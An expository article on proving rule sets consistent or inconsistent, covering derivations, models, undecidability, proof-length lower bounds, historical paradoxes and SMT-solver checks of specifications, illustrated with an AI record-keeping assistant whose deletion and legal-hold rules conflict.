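# Proving rule sets inconsistent, proving them consistent, and the limits of self-certification in AI verification

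## What a specification, a derivation and a contradiction are

A set of rules is inconsistent if some valid chain of reasoning from the rules ends in a contradiction, and consistent if none does. A single chain that ends in a contradiction proves that the set is inconsistent, and anyone can check it line by line. Proving that a set is consistent takes an argument that covers every possible chain, and Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, limits which systems can prove their own consistency.

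Mathematicians took up the problem for its own sake. In the 1920s David Hilbert proposed a programme to prove, by elementary means, that all of mathematics is consistent. The problem is now also a practical one for artificial intelligence. Developers write down how their AI systems should behave and use these documents to train and evaluate the systems. OpenAI publishes a *Model Spec*, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Engineers also write requirements as formulas and use programs to prove that software meets them. Some researchers have asked whether an AI system could prove that its successor will behave safely, which raises the question of what a system can prove about its own reasoning.

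### Checking a system and checking its rules

A specification is a set of rules stating what a system must, may or must not do. It can be three formulas or a hundred pages of English. Two checks involving a specification are easy to confuse. The more familiar one tests whether a system obeys a given specification. For example, a tester sends prompts to a language model and grades the answers against the rules. The other examines only the specification, to determine whether anything could obey all the rules at once.

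Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for the documents that govern language models in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. They observe that most evaluation work treats the specification as the ground truth, whereas they ask whether the specification is consistent. They also explain why testing models is a poor substitute for reading the rules. Two models may disagree about a prompt because their developers trained them differently, even when the text has no flaw. The text may also contain a conflict that every model happens to resolve in the same way, so comparing their answers would not reveal it. A test can also record a violation when every possible answer would have broken a rule.

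### A record-keeping assistant

Suppose an organisation gives two rules to the AI assistant that looks after its records. A legal hold, a term used in the second rule, is an instruction to keep material because a court or a party to a lawsuit may need it as evidence.

- **R1.** If someone has requested the deletion of a record, the assistant must delete it: request → delete.
- **R2.** If a record is under legal hold, the assistant must not delete it: hold → ¬delete.

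The arrow means "if … then" and the sign ¬ means "not". The words *request*, *hold* and *delete* stand for three statements about one record at one time, each of them true or false. A rule counts as true when what happens complies with it. So R1 is true whenever there is no request, because in that case there is nothing for the assistant to get wrong. (This simple notation has no place for a bare permission. A rule that the assistant *may* archive a record is one it can never break.)

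R1 and R2 are consistent. The quickest way to show this is to give a model, an assignment or structure in which all the rules are true. Suppose there is a request and no hold, and the assistant deletes the record. R1 is true because the assistant did what the request called for, and R2 is true because its condition is not met.

One line about one record can rule out a contradiction in all the infinitely many derivations from R1 and R2 because the standard rules of inference never lead from truths to a falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) proves, by induction on the number of steps, that whatever follows from a set of sentences is true in every model of the set. If one derivation from R1 and R2 reached a sentence and another reached its negation, both would be true in the model just given, but no model makes a sentence and its negation true together.

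The converse also holds in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for every" and "there is". Gödel proved in 1930 that every consistent set of first-order sentences has a model. This completeness theorem is different from his incompleteness theorems of the following year. It does not guarantee a model that anyone can write down, and some consistent sets have only infinite models. The record-keeping rules are far simpler. They involve three statements, so a reader can check all eight assignments by hand and find that four are models of R1 and R2. Programs called solvers do the same kind of work on much larger rule sets.

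Laying the eight assignments out by situation and action shows something that the existence of a model conceals.

| Situation | Assistant deletes | Assistant keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No request, no hold | complies | complies |
| Request, no hold | complies | breaks R1 |
| Hold, no request | breaks R2 | complies |
| Request and hold | breaks R2 | breaks R1 |

In the last row, the assistant has no way to comply. This is a situational conflict, a possible situation in which no available action satisfies every rule, even though the rules alone are consistent. R1 and R2 imply only that no record ever has a request and a hold together, ¬(request ∧ hold), where ∧ means "and". That is a coherent belief about the world, but the rules cannot make it true, because the person who asks for the deletion may never have heard of the lawsuit.

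### From a conflict to a contradiction

Now add two more sentences to the specification.

- **R3.** Every record is under legal hold: hold.
- **R4.** A deletion request is always pending: request.

Neither tells the assistant what to do. They describe the setting it works in, and specifications often mix such assumptions with commands. Together they force the last row of the table, and the situational conflict becomes a contradiction that anyone can derive:

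1. request (R4)
2. request → delete (R1)
3. delete (from 1 and 2)
4. hold (R3)
5. hold → ¬delete (R2)
6. ¬delete (from 4 and 5)
7. delete ∧ ¬delete (from 3 and 6)

This list is a derivation, which is a finite sequence of steps from the rules. Each step follows by a fixed rule of inference, and a machine can check it. Steps 3 and 6 use modus ponens, which infers "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Step 7 joins two earlier lines with "and". The last line is a contradiction, so the derivation is also a refutation of the rule set, showing that R1 to R4 are inconsistent. These seven lines are enough to prove this, without looking at any other derivation. Finding no contradiction would have been much less conclusive, because for richer rule sets a search may run forever without settling whether one exists.

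The contradiction needs all four sentences. Take away any one of them and the other three have a model.

A court came close to imposing R3 in May 2025, when OpenAI was facing copyright suits. In *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*, United States magistrate judge Wang (2025) ordered the company to preserve all output log data that it would otherwise delete, whether the reason for deletion was a user's request or a privacy law. The law firm commentary Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* reports that the court refused within days to reconsider or narrow the order, and that by October 2025 it had approved a negotiated change that ended the ongoing duty but required OpenAI to retain what it had already set aside. During those months, an operator bound by R1 as written could not have obeyed both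 R1 and the court.

Drafters usually avoid the trap with an exception. Replace R1 with

- **R1′.** If someone has requested the deletion of a record *and the record is not under hold*, the assistant must delete it: (request ∧ ¬hold) → delete.

Keeping the record now complies with every rule in the situation that caused the conflict, and R1′, R2, R3 and R4 together have a model. European data protection law takes the same approach. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists cases where the right to erasure does not apply, including compliance with a legal obligation and the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims. A drafter could instead keep R1 and rank R2 above it. Someone must notice the conflict before making either repair, and it is easy to miss in a long document, where the two rules may be many pages apart.

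### Three questions about a rule set

"Are these rules consistent?" can mean several things, and the example shows how they differ. Below, *s* stands for a situation (in the example, whether there is a request and whether there is a hold) and *a* for an action (delete or keep). ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

- **∃s∃a:** is there some situation, and some action in it, that satisfies all the rules?
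- **∀s∃a:** does every situation leave at least one action that satisfies all the rules?
- **∃s∀a¬:** is there some situation in which every action breaks a rule?

| Rule set | ∃s∃a | ∀s∃a | ∃s∀a¬ |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R2 | yes | no | yes |
| R1, R2, R3, R4 | no | no | yes |
| R1′, R2 | yes | yes | no |

A model shows that at least one situation has an action that satisfies the rules (∃s∃a), and logical consistency guarantees nothing more. Users of a specification generally want every situation to have such an action (∀s∃a). The negation is that some situation has none (∃s∀a¬), so settling either question settles the other, but the two possible answers require different evidence. One such situation is enough to prove a conflict, while proving that there is no conflict requires covering every situation, which is trivial for a table with four rows and a serious undertaking for a document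 about open-ended conversation.

Xie and colleagues base their definition on ∃s∀a¬. They call two rules inconsistent if the rules carry the same authority and there is a feasible situation in which both apply and no behaviour satisfies both, even after a reader takes the surrounding text into account. This is the situational conflict in the table, and rules that are inconsistent in this sense may still have a model. The definition excludes rules of unequal authority because OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks its sections, and the higher-ranked rule prevails. The surrounding text matters because an exception or a worked example elsewhere may resolve the conflict, as R1′ does here.

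The word "feasible" matters because whether two rules conflict can depend on facts about the world that are not in the rules. If the archive's software refused deletion requests for records under hold, the fourth row of the table could never occur, and R1 and R2 would leave a permitted action in every situation that could. Descriptive sentences such as R3 and R4 supply such facts and so narrow the range of *s*. Here they narrow it to the fourth row, where R1 and R2 leave no permitted action.

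### Consistent is not the same as true

R1, R2 and R3 are consistent without R4, since all three are true of a held record that the assistant keeps and nobody has asked it to delete. But *hold* and R2 imply that the assistant does not delete the record, and this, together with R1, implies that there is no request. The three sentences are therefore consistent but imply that nobody ever asks for a deletion, which is false of almost any real archive.

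A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods, as the archive shows. Readers can easily mistake a proof that some assumptions are consistent for a reason to believe what follows from them. Soundness in this sense requires true assumptions as well as steps that preserve truth. The theorem that justified using models above concerns only the steps.

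### Why one contradiction is enough to ruin a specification

One might hope that the trouble with R1 to R4 stays where it started, in the business of deleting records, and that the rest of the specification is still good for something. In classical logic it is not. Let *P* be the sentence "the assistant never discloses a private record to an outsider", about which R1 to R4 contain nothing whatever. They prove it all the same:

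1. Assume ¬P, that the assistant does at some point disclose a private record.
2. Derive *delete* and *¬delete* from R1 to R4, exactly as before. An extra assumption invalidates none of the steps.
3. The assumption ¬P has led to a contradiction, so conclude ¬¬P.
4. Cancel the double negation: P.

The assumption plays no part in producing the contradiction, and classical logic does not require it to. Starting from P instead of ¬P, the same steps prove that the assistant does disclose a private record. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, a principle logicians call explosion, or *ex falso quodlibet*. Explosion also gives a second definition of consistency, under which a set of sentences is consistent exactly when there is at least one sentence it does not prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves that this definition is equivalent to the usual one.

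This is a serious hazard for anyone who relies on formal proofs of safety. The claim "every system that satisfies R1 to R4 keeps private records private" is a theorem, and a proof checker will accept it, because no system satisfies R1 to R4 and so none can be a counterexample. The proof contains no faulty step, so rereading it more carefully will not reveal the problem. The proof is useful only if the specification has a model, which the proof does not establish.

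R1 and R2 alone do not explode, since they have a model, and they prove nothing about disclosure. But suppose an automated reasoner holds both rules in memory and loads the facts of each day's case. When a request arrives for a record under hold, the reasoner's premises amount to R1 to R4 for that record. The conflict between the rules, which nobody noticed on paper, then produces a contradiction, and the reasoner can derive any answer to any question.

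Paraconsistent logics block the step from a contradiction to an arbitrary conclusion. One motive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), is that hidden contradictions in a computer database would otherwise generate spurious answers to queries. However, several of these logics also give up the ordinary inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". One of the simplest, LP, gives up modus ponens for its basic conditional, so *request* and *request → delete* no longer guarantee *delete*.

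## Why one derivation refutes a rule set and a failed search does not clear it

The seven-line refutation of R1 to R4 was enough because inconsistency is a claim that something exists, and one example proves such a claim. Write S for a finite rule set and Ref(d, S) for "d is a derivation from S whose last line is a contradiction". The two possible verdicts on S are:

- **S is inconsistent:** ∃d Ref(d, S)
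- **S is consistent:** ∀d ¬Ref(d, S)

Logicians call a statement Σ1 if it has the form "there is a *d* such that …" and Π1 if it has the form "for every *d*, …", provided that a machine can check what follows the quantifier for any given *d*. Ref meets this condition. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, requires that for every formal notion of proof, a computer can tell in polynomial time whether a given sequence proves a given formula. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input.

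A single instance proves a Σ1 statement and a single counterexample disproves a Π1 statement, but no number of favourable instances proves a Π1 statement. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is also Π1. Computers have confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but it is still unproved.

Consistency can still be proved. The consistency of R1 and R2 is a Π1 statement, and giving a model proved it in one line. But no mechanical search is guaranteed to find such a proof for every consistent rule set.

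### A search that halts only if the rules are inconsistent

A crude program can search for a refutation of any rule set S. It lists every finite string of symbols, shortest first, and tests whether each one is a derivation from S that ends in a contradiction. The program eventually finds a refutation and halts if S is inconsistent, but runs forever if S is consistent. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) describes this method of proof search as generate-and-test.

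Trying every string of symbols is hopeless in practice. The refutation of R1 to R4 is 22 symbols long, counting each word, logical sign and line break as one, and its seven different symbols can form nearly four quintillion strings of that length. Real theorem provers choose their steps far more cleverly and so find contradictions sooner, but a search that has found none so far still does not show that the rules are consistent.

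A property is semi-decidable if some search always halts when the property holds but may run forever when it doesn't. The search just described shows that inconsistency is semi-decidable. If that search runs for a year without finding a contradiction, we learn only that S has no refutation up to a certain length, and a longer one may still exist.

A program that halted exactly when a rule set was consistent would make consistency decidable. A user could run it alongside the search for a refutation, giving each program a step in turn. One of the two would have to halt, and which one did would show whether the rules were consistent. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* states the general principle that a semi-decidable set is decidable if its complement is also semi-decidable.

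### Why no procedure decides consistency in first-order logic

In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method that decides whether any given first-order sentence is valid, meaning true in every structure. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that no such method exists. It follows that no method decides consistency either, since a sentence A is provable exactly when its negation ¬A, taken as the only rule, is inconsistent.

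Turing's argument turns computer programs into rule sets. In today's terms, for any program and input, one can write first-order rules stating what the machine's memory contains at the start, how each step changes it, and that the machine never halts. If the program halts after *k* steps, one can derive from the rules the contents of memory after each step up to *k*. The derivation then shows that the machine has halted, which contradicts the last rule. If the program never halts, its actual run is a model of the rules. The rules are therefore inconsistent exactly when the program halts.

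A procedure that decided consistency would thus also decide halting, which no program can do. If a program H could decide whether any program halts on a given input, a programmer could write a program D that takes a program's text, uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite. D would then halt on its own text if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

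Church took a different route, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis* explains through a later textbook version that uses a theory of arithmetic called Q. Q has finitely many axioms, so they can be joined with "and" into a single sentence Q\*. A sentence A follows from Q exactly when Q\* → A is a theorem of pure logic, or equivalently, when the axioms of Q together with ¬A are inconsistent. No procedure decides what follows from Q, so none decides consistency. Church claimed that *provability* is undecidable but did not extend the claim to truth in every structure, because that step uses the completeness theorem, whose proof he regarded as non-constructive. The result about consistency does not depend on that step, because consistency concerns only derivations.

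*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) contains a formal, computer-checkable proof that first-order logic over the language of arithmetic is undecidable. According to *Foundations* (2020), first-order provability is already undecidable in a language with one binary relation symbol. A specification that can express "*x* happens later than *y*", together with "for every", "there is" and the usual connectives, therefore has enough vocabulary for the problem to be undecidable.

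### No computable bound on the shortest contradiction

One might still hope for a stopping rule. A rule set of a given size, one might think, must show its contradiction within some calculable number of steps if it has one at all, and a search that got that far without success could stop and declare the rules consistent. Suppose, then, that there were a computable function B such that every inconsistent rule set of *n* symbols had a refutation of at most B(*n*) symbols. This procedure would decide whether S is consistent:

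1. Count the symbols in S and compute B(*n*).
2. List every string of at most B(*n*) symbols. There are finitely many.
3. Test each string. If one is a refutation, S is inconsistent. If none is, S is consistent.

No procedure decides this, so B does not exist.

However fast a computable bound B grows, even if it is 2ⁿ or a tower of *n* exponentials, infinitely many inconsistent rule sets have no refutation within it. If there were only finitely many, a program could store their answers in a table and use the bound to decide the rest, but no program can decide consistency for every rule set. Turing's construction helps explain why refutations can be so long. The rules that describe a program are not much longer than the program, and a short program can run for an enormous time before it halts.

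Chen and Flum (2010), in *On the complexity of Gödel's proof predicate*, start from the corresponding fact about proofs of valid sentences, then ask how hard a *bounded* search is. The problem is to decide, given a sentence φ and a number *n*, whether φ has a proof of length at most *n*. Under an unproved assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, they show that no algorithm can do this in time f(φ) · nᶜ, for any computable function f and constant c. P ≠ NP is the standard conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

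A long failed search is still useful because it rules out every contradiction with a short derivation, and careless drafting may well produce mostly contradictions of that kind. But that is an empirical assumption about the mistakes drafters make. As a matter of logic, a failed search never becomes conclusive, however long it runs.

### In propositional logic the cost reverses

R1 to R4 are in propositional logic, which has no "for every" or "there is", only whole statements combined using "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". With *n* statements there are 2ⁿ assignments of true and false, so a program can check them all and always halt with the correct answer. Consistency and inconsistency are therefore both decidable in propositional logic.

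An asymmetry remains, but now consistency has the short proof. A model has one entry per statement, and anyone can check it quickly. An inconsistent set has no model, and its shortest refutation may be far longer than the rules.

The standard example is a scheduling problem. Suppose that *n* + 1 jobs must each run on one of *n* servers, and no server may run two of them. Mathematicians usually describe the jobs as pigeons and the servers as holes. Let p(i, j) stand for "job *i* runs on server *j*". The rules are:

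- For each job *i*: p(i, 1) ∨ p(i, 2) ∨ … ∨ p(i, n), where ∨ means "or".
- For each server *j* and each pair of jobs *i* and *k*: ¬p(i, j) ∨ ¬p(k, j).

With ten servers this makes 561 rules about 110 statements. A person can see by counting that the rules are inconsistent, but showing this is much harder for a program that uses resolution, a method with a single rule of inference. From "A or *x*" and "B or not *x*", the program infers "A or B". A refutation ends when the program derives an "or" with nothing on either side, which cannot be true.

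Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial bounds the length of the shortest resolution proofs for these formulas. According to a review of the paper, G. S. Tseitin had established an exponential bound in 1970, but only for a restricted form called regular resolution. Later papers usually credit Haken with an exponential bound. *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (2019) gives it as exp(Ω(n)), meaning that the length is at least exp(cn) for some constant c > 0 once *n* is large. Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, instead credit the exponential bound to later extensions of Haken's technique. On all these accounts, the proofs outgrow every polynomial.

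The difficulty comes from resolution, and other methods can reach the same contradiction easily. Haken notes that *extended* resolution, which lets a proof introduce new statements as abbreviations, has polynomial-length proofs of the same formulas. Each step of the argument removes one job and one server. Job *n* + 1 leaves the schedule, and any job on server *n* moves to the server that job *n* + 1 was using. This leaves *n* jobs on *n* − 1 servers, still with no sharing. The proof describes the new arrangement with the abbreviation q(i, j), which stands for "job *i* was on server *j*, or it was on server *n* and job *n* + 1 was on server *j*". Repeating the step ends with two jobs on one server, which the rules forbid. Without abbreviations, resolution has no compact way to describe the new arrangement.

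Adding jobs also makes the contradiction easier to reach, relative to the size of the problem. *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* cites a result of Buss and Pitassi that once there are about exp(√(n log n)) jobs, resolution can refute the rules with a proof whose length is polynomial in the number of jobs. So a schedule over capacity by one job can be harder to refute, for its size, than one far over capacity.

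Researchers have since looked for similar limits on stronger systems. Braun (2026), in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, studies a system that can also reason about whether the number of true statements in a set is odd or even. The rules are written with each pigeon's hole number in binary. According to the manuscript, deriving a contradiction from the rules for n = 2^ℓ holes takes more than exp(n / (32768ℓ²)) lines when ℓ is at least 32. At ℓ = 32, which is about 4.3 billion holes, the bound is e¹²⁸, or roughly 10⁵⁵ lines. Braun acknowledges substantial assistance from Claude and GPT models.

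We can also prove that a search for a short refutation must fail, without running the search. We can write the claim "the pigeonhole rules have a resolution refutation of size nᵏ" as a propositional formula. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) shows that these formulas, which are false for large *n*, have refutations of quasipolynomial size in a somewhat stronger system. Quasipolynomial size grows slightly faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

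No one knows whether any proof system gives every inconsistent set of propositional rules a short refutation. Cook and Reckhow proved in 1979, as Pudlak reports, that some propositional proof system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies if and only if NP = coNP. This applies to rule sets because refuting one amounts to proving that its negation is a tautology. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a machine can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. Deciding whether propositional rules are consistent is in NP, with a model as the certificate. Most complexity theorists expect NP and coNP to differ. If they do, then for every proof system whose proofs a machine can check quickly, there are inconsistent rule sets whose shortest refutations are too long to write down.

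### Searching for finite models as well

First-order rules have no finite list of assignments to try, but a program can still search for a finite model by checking the rules in every structure with one element, then every structure with two, and so on. The search halts if a finite model exists. Running it alongside a search for a refutation settles many cases that either search would leave open on its own.

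It does not settle all of them. Suppose an organisation adopts three rules about the actions of an AI system:

- **V1.** Every action is reviewed by a later action: ∀x∃y (later(y, x) ∧ reviews(y, x)).
- **V2.** If one action is later than a second, and the second is later than a third, then the first is later than the third.
- **V3.** No action is later than itself.

No finite set of actions satisfies these rules. For any action a₁, V1 requires a later action a₂ that reviews it, a later action a₃ that reviews a₂, and so on. If there are only *k* actions, some action appears twice among the first *k* + 1 in this chain. V2 makes that action later than itself, which V3 forbids.

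A program that looks for finite models will therefore try sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. There are 2^(2k²) structures with *k* elements and two binary relations, which is 262,144 for three elements, and none of them satisfies all three rules. The search for a contradiction also runs forever, because the rules are consistent. All three are true if the actions are the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, …, "later" means "greater", and each number *n* + 1 reviews the number *n*.

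A person can find this model quickly, and a programmer could extend a program to try the natural numbers too. More sophisticated provers can also recognise some consistent rule sets. Such additions cover more cases, but none can cover them all. If some third search recognised every consistent rule set that has only infinite models, then running all three searches together would decide consistency, which Church and Turing proved impossible.

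V1 to V3 are consistent because the natural numbers satisfy them, but a system that performs only finitely many actions will leave its last action unreviewed. Whoever wrote the rules probably wants to know whether they have a *finite* model, and for that question the asymmetry is reversed. A search can confirm that a finite model exists by finding one. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure decides whether a first-order sentence has a finite model, so no search can confirm every case in which there is none. His theorem also implies that no computable function of the length of the rules bounds the size of their smallest finite model, so there is no computable size at which the search can stop and conclude that none exists. The proof again encodes machines, this time so that the rules have a finite model exactly when the machine halts.

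Drafters can avoid this problem by limiting the form of their rules. If every rule has the form "there are … such that for all …", with no function symbols, then a consistent rule set has a model with no more elements than the rules name or say exist (or one element, if they mention none). Checking all structures up to that size therefore determines whether the rules are consistent. Rules such as "for every record, if someone has requested its deletion, the assistant must delete it" fit this form. V1 does not, because its "there is" comes after a "for every", so each new action requires another. *Foundations* describes other decidable fragments, including sentences with only "for every" in front and equality as the sole built-in relation.

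In the last two rows of the table, a rule set is consistent if it has a model of the kind named. In second-order logic, rules can refer to "every property" as well as "every thing". No sound system of derivation for this logic is complete, so some second-order rule sets have no model even though no derivation from them ends in a contradiction.

| Rules written in | Can a search confirm every inconsistency? | Can a search confirm every consistency? |
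|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | yes | yes |
| First-order logic, "there are … for all …" form, no function symbols | yes | yes |
| First-order logic | yes | no |
| First-order logic, finite models only | no | yes |
| Second-order logic, standard models | no | no |

### Four systems that one derivation refuted

Several times, logicians have published a system meant as a foundation for mathematics, and a colleague has then derived a contradiction from it. The dates below are publication dates, except for that of Russell's letter.

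| System | Appeared | Refuted | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frege, *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* | 1893 | Russell, 1902 | type theory and axiomatic set theory, both 1908 |
| Church's logic | 1932 | Kleene and Rosser, 1935 | the lambda-calculus without the logical axioms |
| Quine, *Mathematical Logic* | 1940 | Rosser, 1942 | a restriction by Hao Wang, 1950 |
| Martin-Löf's type theory | 1971 | Girard, 1972 | no type of all types |

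Gottlob Frege wanted to derive arithmetic from logic alone. One of his axioms implies that for every condition there is a collection of exactly the things that meet it. Bertrand Russell wrote to him in June 1902, when the second volume of the work was with the printer, and pointed out what follows if the condition is "not a member of itself". In modern notation, with *r* as the name of the collection:

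1. ∀x (x ∈ r ↔ x ∉ x)
2. r ∈ r ↔ r ∉ r (from 1, taking *x* to be *r*)

A sentence equivalent to its own negation gives a contradiction in a few more steps. Frege's system had stood for nine years. He hurriedly added an appendix with a weaker axiom, but Stanisław Leśniewski later showed that this version also fails if there is more than one object. Others made the lasting repairs. In Russell's theory of types, a property must have a higher type than the things it applies to, so line 2 is no longer a meaningful sentence (Cantini and Bruni, 2021, *Paradoxes and Contemporary Logic*). Ernst Zermelo's set theory lets a condition select members only from a set already given.

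Church knew about Russell's paradox and designed his system to avoid it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lambda Calculi*, he restricted free variables and the law of excluded middle, the principle that every sentence is either true or false. Cantini and Bruni add that he hoped to prevent contradictions by letting a function be undefined for some arguments. His students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser refuted the system within three years, along with a related one by Haskell Curry.

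Their proof was intricate. In 1942 Curry found a much simpler one, which Rosser (1984), in *Highlights of the History of the Lambda-Calculus*, writes out. In these systems, for any sentence A there is an expression Φ that is equal to Φ → A. Then:

1. Φ → Φ (an axiom)
2. Φ → (Φ → A) (from 1, replacing the second Φ by its equal)
3. Φ → A (from 2, by the principle that P → (P → Q) implies P → Q)
4. Φ (from 3, since Φ → A is equal to Φ)
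5. A (from 3 and 4)

A can be any sentence, so the system proves everything. The derivation doesn't use negation, so a logic that only blocked explosion would not stop it. The derivation is also very short, but Curry's paper came seven years after Kleene and Rosser's, which shows that even a short refutation can take years to find.

One part of these systems, Curry's combinatory calculus, survived. Before anyone added logical axioms to this theory of functions, Curry had proved that it could not make all functions equal. Church and Rosser proved a stronger result for the lambda-calculus in 1936, and the calculus later influenced the programming language Lisp. Attempts to restore the logic were less successful. Rosser recounts that Frederic Fitch and Wilhelm Ackermann each proved a weakened system consistent, but that both systems were too weak to serve as a foundation for mathematics. Curry's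 new axioms for types led to another contradiction, which he reported in 1955 and removed by restricting the axioms. Titgemeyer showed in 1961 that a further version, which Cogan had published in 1955, was also inconsistent.

Two years after W. V. Quine's *Mathematical Logic* was published, Rosser derived the Burali-Forti paradox from it. Ordinals are numbers that measure well-ordered sequences, and the paradox is that if the collection of all ordinals is a set, it has an ordinal greater than every ordinal. Under Quine's rule for deciding which collections are sets, this collection was a set. In 1950 the logician Hao Wang repaired the rule by restricting the conditions that define a set to those that refer only to sets, and Quine adopted the repair in the revised edition of 1951.

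Per Martin-Löf's 1971 type theory included a type of all types, which was therefore a member of itself. In 1972 Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from that assumption, using an argument related to Burali-Forti's. Martin-Löf dropped the assumption, and his later theories have a series of universes, each a member of the next. Proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean, which engineers and mathematicians use to check proofs, have the same kind of hierarchy.

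## Searching formal specifications for contradictions with solvers

Logicians took months or years to refute the systems of Frege, Church and Quine. Engineers usually write software specifications in weaker logics, where a program called a solver can search for contradictions. A solver decides whether a list of formulas can all be true together. SAT solvers handle propositional logic, and SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers also handle numbers, functions and other kinds of data. Z3, from Microsoft Research, is one of the most widely used SMT solvers.

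### Encoding the rules and reading the answer

The user declares the statements, asserts the rules and asks for a verdict. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, R1 and R2 from the record-keeping example look like this:

```
(set-option :produce-unsat-cores true)
(declare-const request Bool)
(declare-const hold Bool)
(declare-const delete Bool)
(assert (! (=> request delete) :named R1))
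(assert (! (=> hold (not delete)) :named R2))
(check-sat)
```

The sign `=>` means "if … then", and `:named` attaches a label that the solver can use in its answer.

For these two rules, the solver returns "satisfiable" and can also supply a model. The model may be trivial, with no request, no hold and no deletion, but it is enough to prove the rules consistent.

If the user adds R3 and R4, the answer changes to "unsatisfiable". The solver can then return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the rules that cannot all hold together. Here the core contains all four rules, because any three of them have a model. In a specification with hundreds of rules, a core of three or four shows the drafter where to look. Solvers do not always return the smallest core, but the user can shrink one by removing rules one at a time, as long as the remaining rules stay unsatisfiable.

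The third possible answer is "unknown", which is no evidence that the rules are consistent. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sequent-Prover* that Z3 returns it when its procedure is incomplete or runs out of time. With propositional rules, a solver returns "unknown" only if it runs out of time or memory. Rules that multiply integer variables, or that freely mix "for every" and "there is", belong to logics that no procedure can decide, so many specification writers avoid such rules.

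### Queries for an impossible situation, a dead rule and a redundant one

A solver can check more than whether a whole rule set is consistent. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) define four queries for a set of requirements. Most of the requirements have the form "if *p*, then *q*". Hall and Eiers keep the requirements separate from a set of background facts C, such as the fact that a flow rate is never negative.

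- **Global consistency:** can C and all the requirements be true together?
- **Vacuity:** can C and *p* be true together? If not, the requirement never applies.
- **Violatability:** can C, *p* and ¬*q* be true together? If not, the facts alone already rule out any violation.
- **Redundancy:** can C, all the *other* requirements, *p* and ¬*q* be true together? If not, the other requirements already enforce this one.

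Detecting a situational conflict requires a fifth query, which checks whether every action breaks a rule in some situation. The record-keeping assistant has two possible actions, so the user can write out both cases. If the assistant deletes the record, R1 is true and R2 fails exactly when there is a hold. If it keeps the record, R2 is true and R1 fails exactly when there is a request. "Every action breaks a rule" therefore simplifies to *request ∧ hold*. The solver returns "satisfiable", and its model is the situation that causes the conflict.

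Now suppose that a drafter has thought of this situation and adds a rule for it:

- **R5.** If someone has requested the deletion of a record under hold, the assistant must notify the legal team: (request ∧ hold) → notify.

R5 is not vacuous, because no background fact prevents a record from having both a request and a hold. But the redundancy query, which combines R1, R2, *request ∧ hold* and ¬*notify*, comes back "unsatisfiable". R1 and R2 already imply that no record has both, so in logic they enforce R5 by making its condition impossible. The only rule that provides for the conflict looks superfluous *because of* the conflict, and a drafter who deleted it to tidy up would make the specification worse. (If the archive's software really did refuse deletion requests for records under hold, that would be a background fact, and R5 would be vacuous.)

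Hall and Eiers found the same pattern in a real specification. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to translate 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine into formulas over 85 variables. The result was consistent, and none of its 39 conditional requirements was vacuous, but two requirements were redundant. One requires the machine to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the venous pressure falls below its lower limit. Another requirement states that the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg away from that limit, which the translation encoded as staying above it. If this were always true of the machine, the alarm condition would never occur, but the alarm exists for when the pressure does not stay where it should. Hall and Eiers therefore treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to recheck the requirements, rather than as proof of a defect.

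A specification can also be consistent as a whole while one of its promises is impossible to keep. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (Khoja, Kölbl and colleagues, 2025) presents ContractCheck, a tool for checking agreements to buy a company. In its running example, Eva sells a pretzel bakery to Chris for €40,000, with payment and transfer both due on day 28. The contract also records that a bank owns the bakery as security for Eva's debts. When ContractCheck tests whether Eva can perform the transfer, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", with a core containing the statements that the bank is the owner and that Eva is the owner. When it tests whether the contract has any valid execution, the solver returns "satisfiable", because Chris can pay on day 28 and withdraw from the contract on day 29. Withdrawal is Chris's only option, which the second test alone would not reveal,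 so ContractCheck tests each claim separately as well as the whole contract.

Khoja and colleagues then planted five errors in a 21-page contract based on a standard German template. One error set the minimum compensation at €20,000 but capped total liability at €18,000 (1% of the €1.8 million price), so the seller could never owe any compensation. The query about the whole contract found a valid execution and so revealed none of the five errors. The more specific queries found them all, and the slowest of the 109 queries took 0.03 seconds. Solvers are therefore fast enough for documents of this length, but the test doesn't measure how many errors the tool would find in ordinary contracts, since the researchers chose the errors and translated the clauses by hand.

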